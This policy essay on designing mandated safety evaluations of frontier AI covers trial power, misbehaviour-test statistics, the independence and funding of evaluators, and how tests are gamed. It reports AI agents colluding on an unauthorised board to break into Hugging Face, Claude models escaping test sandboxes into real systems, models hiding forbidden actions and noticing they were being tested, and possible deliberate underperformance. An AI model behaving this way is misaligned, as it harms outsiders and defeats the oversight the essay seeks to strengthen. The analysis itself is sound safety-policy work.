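The laboratory trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks, but it didn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success much less likely or 2.6 times as likely. The FDA would not have let a company sell a diabetes drug on that evidence, because its limit for the upper end of such an interval was 1.8.

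The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Both they and outside forecasters guessed too high. With so few successes, the trial's power, or its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, was only about 36%.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the success rate without the model, and p2 is the success rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For 95% power, 1.645 replaces 0.84.

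| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 138 | 228 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 715 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 | 526 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 | 65 |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead stresses false alarms and would allow only a 0.5% chance of one for a new claim. The first recommendation makes more sense for a mandated safety test, because a miss could lead to a catastrophe, while a false alarm leads to a second trial or some unnecessary safeguards.

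Showing that a model is safe is harder still. A trial needs about 88 successes to rule out a doubling of the success rate, according to the formula for the diabetes trials. If 6.6% of people succeed, the trial needs more than 1,300 participants. The actual trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator that helped run it.

A regulator can reduce the number of participants needed by choosing a task that more people can finish. As the table shows, detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 5% to 10% takes 432 people per group, but detecting one from 30% to 60% takes only 40. The easier task is a stand-in for the harder one that matters, so graders should also record how far everyone gets on the harder task. Several developers could also run trials with the same design and pool the results, as the asthma companies did.

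Small studies can also be useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that it is worth describing closely how people use AI, even when there are too few participants for a firm statistical answer. The reanalysis of the chats and notebooks supports this, since it revealed more about why people failed than the original success rates did. A mandate should therefore require developers to keep such records, but it should not let them present a null result from a small study as proof of safety.

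### Giving a model a chance to misbehave

A misbehaviour test measures what a model tends to do with its abilities. Researchers build a simulated workplace and give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to cheat or exceed its authority. They run the test many times with variations and count the violations. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported rare cases in which Anthropic's models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

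Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 runs with no misbehaviour, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves less than about once in 100 runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs with no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in one of the 30,000, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 6,300.

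The regulator should choose the rate based on how much people will use the model. At 1 in 10,000, a model that does ten million tasks a day would misbehave 1,000 times a day. This may be tolerable if the model skips a check in a spreadsheet, but not if it breaks into other companies' computers.

The formula requires runs that don't affect one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the agents influenced one another, the episode was closer to a single run than to 1,200 separate trials with a 58% rate of misbehaviour. In another run, perhaps none of them would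 have attacked.

The runs also have to cover the right situations. Thirty thousand runs of one office scenario reveal little about what a model would do in a hospital. Ordinary tasks rarely include a strong temptation, so researchers should include tempting tasks more often than they occur in real use and correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Even then, the estimate may be too low if the model can tell that it is being tested.

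### Releasing a model in stages

Some effects appear only when people use a model for real work. A staged release can measure these effects. The developer gives access to a randomly chosen share of eligible users, compares their outcomes with those of users still waiting, and widens access if the results are good enough.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was limited but not randomised. According to the system card, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this would help attackers as well as defenders, the company gave the model only to a small number of partners, although its own safety policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, disclosing and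 fixing them had become slower than finding them.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic found that it performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because its filters pass such requests to Opus 4.8.

The limited release gave defenders a head start and revealed a shortage of people to fix flaws, which a test of the model alone would have missed. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the flaws the partners would have found with older tools. A regulator could have required the company to give a randomly chosen half of the willing organisations access a month before the rest, and then compared how many flaws each half found and fixed. This would have left the second half exposed to attack for longer. The partners also shared methods with one another, according to Anthropic,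 and this would have made the comparison less reliable.

Researchers can reduce that kind of sharing by assigning whole groups. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Some used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others continued as before. But pupils in the same classroom tend to have similar results, so each pupil adds less information. If each group has m people whose results have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that assigns them individually. The analysis covered 1,423 pupils, or about 30 per classroom. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would be about as informative as one that assigned 210 pupils individually.

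Eight weeks may also be too short to reveal harms that build up slowly. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine somebody who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic answer is acceptable, but over months the person may find other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues conclude that a developer who checks only single answers cannot show that long-term use is safe. They also warn that an average can hide harm to a minority. They add that lonely people may use chatbots more, so simply comparing heavy and light users would prove little.

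A developer could study the effects of a chatbot's memory by turning it off for a random group of users and surveying everyone after six months. The study would need about 7,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that memory raised the rate of some serious problem from 1% to 1.5%. That is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users and almost impossible for anyone else, which makes such studies good candidates for a mandate.

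### What the mandate should fix in advance

The comparison group determines what the trial measures. Comparing a new model with the internet alone shows how much AI helps in total, while comparing it with last year's model shows only what the new one adds. If each of ten successive models makes success 10% more likely than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but together the models raise the success rate about 2.6-fold. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023, and a mandate should require a similarly fixed starting point. It should also require checks for cheating, since 4 of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI.

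The order should specify the exact model version and which safeguards are on. Testing with the safeguards off shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around them, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could do. In Zhang's study, 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so the two results may differ less than developers hope.

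Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, is harder to specify. A developer can get a low score simply by using poor instructions, withholding tools, or counting a refusal to answer as a lack of ability. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, improves its instructions after studying the failures, and reports the highest score. But it admits that it found oversights late in testing that could have made it underestimate its models.

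The mandate could set a minimum for tools, attempts and staff time, and let an outside team try to beat the developer's score. If the outsiders succeed easily, the developer has not tried hard enough. A trial with people can add a third group that gets the model and advice on how to use it. One trial in the review of education studies gave some students ChatGPT and others ChatGPT with such advice. Any difference between two such groups would show how much a trial with untrained users underestimates the model.

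The developer must also commit to an endpoint and an analysis before it sees any results. The researchers in the laboratory trial registered their main endpoint before the trial began and their full analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. They also disclosed that they relaxed one standard on the second day because too few people met it. Dangerous details of a plan don't have to be public. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government AI institutes keep them in a secure register and review the methods before the trial starts.

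Finally, the order needs a stopping rule. If researchers check for a significant result five times during a trial, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A developer is more likely to stop too early in the hope of finding nothing, since a small trial usually produces a null result. The order should therefore bar the developer from stopping for lack of an effect until the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit in the order. An independent committee should still be able to stop the trial at any time if participants are in danger.

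### When a stronger model arrives first

METR counted four new frontier models released during the eight-week laboratory trial. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. This made the trial more realistic, but its result reflects a changing mixture of models. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the models were at least six months old.

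A null result goes out of date faster than a finding of danger, because the next model will probably help people more. A regulator could therefore give each null result an expiry date, and withdraw the result sooner if a new model does much better on the steps where participants went wrong. Officials can check this quickly by giving the new model the questions that participants asked the old one. If a new model comes out during a trial, the original groups should normally continue with the old model, and the researchers can add a group for the new one. Most of the cost is fixed, so METR thinks adding a model is fairly simple.

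METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with automated tests for each model in between. It limits this schedule to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for instance by strengthening the filters after a bad result, so it excludes models with published weights.

An old trial can still help set the size of the next one, because it showed how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A regulator should collect forecasts like these before a trial, because they show how much a given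 result ought to change the regulator's decision.

### Experiments that cause harm

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which a test of hacking ability harmed outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks.

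A government that orders such tests shares responsibility for what happens. Its mandate should require developers to block outside connections by default, and someone outside the test team should try to break out of the test environment before each series of runs. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not count as containment. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, so developers should keep scoring code and answers on separate machines and isolate agents from one another. They should start with a few agents and add more only after checking the records. An automatic monitor should halt everything at the first attempt to reach an outside address, and a person on duty should be able to do the same.

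A sealed test is less realistic because real attackers use the internet. Developers can build copies of common online services inside the test environment, but these won't fully make up for the loss. The loss is worth accepting because the harm in these cases fell on people who had never agreed to take part. The developer should have to tell the victims and the regulator promptly about any escape, and it should pay for the damage even though the government ordered the test.

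Trials with people have their own dangers. The laboratory trial taught novices skills that somebody could misuse, so the researchers chose a harmless virus, trained everyone in safety and had an ethics board approve the plan. Gupta and colleagues asked hundreds of people to imagine being a mass murderer, and gave them a page about the attacker's life and radicalisation to help them do so. A mandate for such a study should require screening and support for participants, and secure storage for the plans they write.

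A regulator should also subtract the expected harm of an experiment from the value of its result. For example, a full laboratory trial of whether a model can help experts design a new disease might create such a disease. In such cases, the regulator should order tests of separate harmless steps and accept a less certain answer.

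## Choosing who runs the tests and who pays

A regulator that orders an experiment also has to decide who will run it. The developer can run it under the regulator's rules or hire an outside evaluator, or a public body can run it. The newest idea is to place outside evaluators inside the company, where they work alongside its staff for months.

| | Developer | Evaluator the developer hires | Public body | Evaluator inside the company |
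|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but may know little about weapons | Often specialises in one risk | Can use classified knowledge, but pays less than industry | Specialists who get to know the company's systems |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Close to a senior employee's, if the company keeps its word |
| Speed | Fast | Has to negotiate and set up each time | Slow to build, quick once it has staff | Can start while a model is still in training |
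| Secrecy | No secrets leave | Some leave | Some leave, but officials can be used to handling secrets | Secrets can stay on company machines |
| Cost | Lowest | Market rate | Its own staff and computers | Highest, because the team is permanent |
| Pressure to please | Strongest | The next contract | Politicians, and developers if testing is voluntary | Daily contact with staff, and the wish to stay |

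Drug companies run their own trials under the FDA's supervision. An AI regulator could similarly supervise automated tests by sending the developer new tasks and requiring a full record of every run. This would work less well when the result depends on how hard the tester tries. Somebody trying to get weapons advice out of a model has to decide when to give up, and a developer's staff have a reason to give up early.

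Outside testers have less reason to give up early, but they depend on the developer for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new law on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

A public body does not depend on winning the next contract, and for some risks only a public body can run the tests. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons since 2024, and much of what a tester needs to know is classified. Public testers can also be quick. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within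 one business day. But the companies volunteered for these tests, and a public body that can test only when invited has some of the same worries as Bauer-Kahan's evaluators.

Placing evaluators inside companies became popular in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that this arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

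Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may also come to see things the engineers' way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had this problem with the inspectors it stations at every working plant, and it normally moves them after seven years at most. An AI regulator should rotate evaluators much sooner, since seven years would cover most of the history of large language models.

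### How payment affects findings

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

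The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. The auditors were paid from a central pool, at a fixed fee meant to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers then repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

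Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The effect also held within audit firms that worked under both systems, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories audited under the new rules then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

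The new rules were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how well random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements or the fixed fee. Pollution is also easier to audit than a frontier model, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. For automated tests, an AI regulator could copy the repeat measurements by having another team rerun a fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model. Repeating a laboratory trial would cost too much, but a second team could regrade the participants' work. Random assignment is harder to copy while only a few organisations can test for a given risk.

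Drug research shows a subtler effect of money. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, covered 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. Drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for favourable results on harms was 1.37, but its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

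Sponsored studies were not obviously worse by the usual measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Part of the difference may arise because companies can choose to sponsor trials of their most promising drugs. But that cannot explain the results of trials that compare two companies' drugs directly. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, even though the drugs can't all be better than one another. Sponsors could get these results without faking anything, for example by choosing the competitor's dose or which outcome to emphasise.

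Some testers fake results. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company, ran perhaps a third of American toxicology studies in the 1970s, for makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. In 1976 an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of its records. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals without recording it. Regulators examined 867 of the company's studies and judged 618 invalid. A court convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

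The FDA responded in 1978 with rules for good laboratory practice. A laboratory must now write down its plan before a study, put a named person in charge, keep the raw data, and have the work checked by a quality unit separate from the people doing it. An AI mandate should apply these rules to every kind of tester, at little cost. The rules would have caught Industrial Bio-Test, but they would not have stopped the antipsychotic trials, in which the sponsors needed only to choose a favourable comparison. So the regulator should keep control of the study design even where it lets a developer choose and pay the tester.

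### What an evaluator needs to see

The access an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to establish. Query access, which lets the evaluator send requests and read the answers, can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, because a few clear successes at a harmful task are sufficient evidence. It is a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe. The model may have failed at the task because of a filter that an attacker could remove, or because the tester gave up too soon.

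An evaluator therefore needs versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had given American and British government testers several versions, from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about its filters. The testers used this access to find weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed, including a general method for getting around the filters.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can inspect its weights and computations and train it further. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this allows stronger attacks and better explanations of the model's behavior. It also lets the evaluator check how easily someone could train the model to stop refusing requests. Developers reasonably fear theft, but the evaluator can work on the developer's machines without holding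 a copy of the model.

Even a partial view of how a model reaches its answers can help testers. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. This let METR look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it was published.

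Usage data can show things that no test can, such as how often people ask for help with weapons and how often they get it. An evaluator can learn this without reading private conversations by writing the analysis, having the developer run it, and receiving only the totals. A second evaluator can check a small sample under strict confidentiality. Outside evaluators have had very little access of this kind, so a mandate would probably add the most here.

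Evaluators also run out of time. METR noted in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a fairly short period and with only simple supporting software. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour but declined to give a formal assessment without much more work, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic released the model without one. A mandate could set a minimum testing period, perhaps six weeks, starting when the evaluator has working access to a near-final version.

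More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who assess risks, except to customers' sensitive data, and the right to speak to staff alone and to the board directly. No payment should depend on what the evaluators find, and their funding should continue if the findings are unflattering. Each company should also take in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. The signatories have an obvious interest in more work for evaluators, but most of these conditions would make the work harder to do badly. Requiring several organisations is especially useful because a developer would struggle to win over all of them.

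### California's verification organisations

California passed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. The first, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to select "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must hold working groups on standards and set criteria for choosing the organisations. The organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year.

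The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier version, under which an auditor would have to enrol and pay a fee before conducting any "covered audit", meaning one that another state law requires. The public could report an auditor for misconduct.

Neither of these laws requires frontier developers to undergo a test, so the profession they prepare won't have much to do. Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. That would have given developers a reason to get certified, but also a good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories had when they could choose their own auditors. The legislature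 was right to drop this presumption, at least until the state has a way to check the certifiers' work.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, moved the deadline for publishing the selection criteria up to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the registry. Newsom also asked for advice on whether the state should go further and require every large frontier developer to "embed designated independent verification organizations onsite in their labs" for periodic audits and evaluations.

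The agency answered in November, after consulting four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The summary doesn't specify whether evaluators would have to work on site. But outsiders can hardly test a model during training without access to the company's systems, so in practice the proposal comes close to embedding evaluators.

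None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California does require testing, it should also decide who matches evaluators with developers. If the state only approves a list of organisations and lets each developer choose and pay its own evaluator, it would repeat the system that failed in Gujarat, although the auditors would be better qualified.

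### What tests cost and where the money comes from

Automated tests are cheap by the standards of frontier AI. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ran more than 21,000 tests of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in usage costs. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. The main cost of a team inside a company is salaries, and people with the right skills could earn a great deal working for the developer instead.

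Suppose each developer must have two such trials a year ($3.8 million), ten rounds of automated testing ($0.4 million), and six resident evaluators at $500,000 each ($3 million). The total, $7.2 million, is less than 1.5% of revenue even for a developer that only just meets the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. Cost is a weak objection to testing the largest developers, though it would be a serious one for a small company. These figures leave out the time of the developer's own engineers.

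The simplest way to fund the tests is to have each developer pay its own evaluator. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk instead of on taxpayers. But it also creates the conflict of interest that Gujarat's factories exploited, and a developer that pays for each test separately will argue against every extra one.

A pooled fund avoids both problems. Developers pay a levy whether or not they are tested that month, and the regulator or an independent board uses the money to hire evaluators and assign them. With eight developers, the example would cost about $58 million a year. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.06% would cover it. Spending on computing would be a fairer basis than revenue for both the levy and the threshold that triggers testing. The fund needs a fixed budget so that the regulator has to consider what tests cost before ordering them.

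Who controls the pool can affect how strict the tests are. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such a body could hire experts quickly and would not depend on any one company. But its members would still share an interest in easy tests, so a government agency would have to approve its standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA.

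Public money gives developers the least influence, but legislatures can cut it. Britain has funded its AI Security Institute at around £66 million a year, several times the budget of its American counterpart. A compulsory fee paid to a public regulator combines some of the advantages of public and industry funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they do not choose their inspectors. The FDA also charges drug companies fees, but Congress has to renew them every five years, and the industry negotiates over review deadlines each time. To avoid this, an AI levy should be permanent unless the legislature repeals it.

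Some evaluators take no money from developers. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluating companies' models, though companies have given it free access and computing credits. This removes one source of pressure, but donors have opinions too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risks. A link to a donor does not make a finding wrong, but an evaluator whose supporters expect danger may be under pressure to find it. A regulator should therefore apply the same repeat checks to alarming results as to reassuring ones.

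Charging evaluators fees would be a mistake. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that California's auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the version of the bill it considered. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that, but a small group of virus experts probably could not.

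### Whether there are enough evaluators

A mandate could fail because too few people can do the work. Testing a model for help with bioweapons takes somebody who understands both virology and language models, and developers hire many of the people who understand both. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. If a law requires more evaluations than competent people can perform, incompetent people will perform the rest, and developers will have certificates that are weak evidence of safety.

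Bommasani and colleagues write in the California report that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than work on developers' own teams. A large and varied crowd has an advantage in tasks such as searching for ways around a filter. But people who are willing to evaluate risks are not necessarily skilled at it, and nobody should give thousands of volunteers a frontier model without safeguards.

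A mandate for frontier models would cover very few companies, so it would need few evaluators. Giving each of eight developers a team of five for each of four risks would take 160 people. Some could come from outside AI, since professional hackers already test computer systems and contract research companies already run trials with human participants. A regulator that assigns evaluators from a central pool could also send those with scarce skills where they matter most, and have one virology team design a trial that several developers share.

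Qualified evaluators are still scarce in 2026, so it makes sense to start with the few largest developers and one or two risks. Waiting for enough evaluators would probably take a long time, since few people will train for a job that no law requires anyone to fill. Meanwhile, if the regulator cannot find a qualified evaluator, it should make an exception to the test and say so publicly. The EU's code leaves the search to the developer, which has little reason to look hard.

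## Checking compliance, detecting gamed tests and publishing results

Even a well-designed test with a qualified evaluator may not produce a trustworthy result. The company may never run the test, or may run it and game it. The model may also detect the test and behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Each failure leaves different evidence, so a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

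### When nobody runs the test

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Every year an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias and publish a summary of the audit on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool.

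To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of the group that the tool selects by the highest share it selects from any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal treatment, but the New York law sets no minimum.

Missing data can make the ratio misleading. Suppose 40 more applicants, all women, left the question about sex blank, and the tool selected five of them. The true ratio would then be 0.67. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 once it accounted for applicants with missing data.

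The larger problem is that few audits can be found. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

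These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer stays outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

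An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Employers also have a good reason not to publish, since a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results kept them private.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, and the New York State Comptroller's review of December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the reviewers' findings. Operators at the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the reviewers' calls about hiring tools. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the reviewers found at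 least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem, because officials can check training compute more easily than a tool's influence on a hiring manager. But developers still decide whether an update is a substantial modification, and whether an internal model is much more capable than their public ones. A regulator should ensure that each decision not to test is visible. It could require every company above the computing threshold to list its frontier models and, for each one, either file a test by a set date or sign a statement explaining why no test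 is due. A public register would then show which tests are overdue, as the drug trial registry lets anyone spot a late study.

The register should also record refusals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when a developer declines to give Britain's AI Security Institute access before a release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A developer could still leave a model off its list, so the regulator would need to compare the list with data-centre records and protect employees who report omissions.

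### When the company games the test

Volkswagen ran the required emissions tests, and its diesel cars passed because they contained software that detected a test and turned on the full pollution controls only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The Congressional Research Service puts the reported number of affected vehicles at 11 million worldwide.

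The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the tests that exposed this fraud because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. CAFEE, a research centre at West Virginia University, tested three cars sold in the United States, in the laboratory and on the road, between March and May 2013 (CAFEE, 2019). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the US standard by 15 to 35 times on the road and another by 5 to 20 times. CAFEE delivered its final report in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015.

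The Environmental Protection Agency tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. Neither those tests nor the manufacturers' checks on cars already in use had revealed a problem. Running the laboratory test more often would not have helped, because the software would have detected it each time. The large difference between road and laboratory results exposed the fraud.

The EU had been preparing road tests before the scandal, and it made them compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A car carries portable instruments on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, in towns, in the country and on motorways. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. This allowance was generous, and the EU later tightened it, but even at first the road test was much harder to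 cheat than the laboratory one.

An AI developer can game a test by training its model on the expected questions, by submitting a different version from the one it sells, or by running the test several times and reporting the best result. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That version came second, while the publicly released version later came 32nd. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", so its conduct was much less deceptive than Volkswagen's, but the result could easily have misled anyone choosing a model from the ranking.

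Picking the best result is a problem even if every run is honest. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that tries five similar versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass.

### Safeguards against gaming

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Training on the expected questions | A special version made for the test |
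| Unannounced random retesting | Invented results, lucky passes and special versions | Anything that distorts both tests |
| Matching the tested model to the deployed one | Special versions | Training on the expected questions |
| Registering tests before they start | Tests dropped after bad results, and the best of several runs | Private rehearsals |

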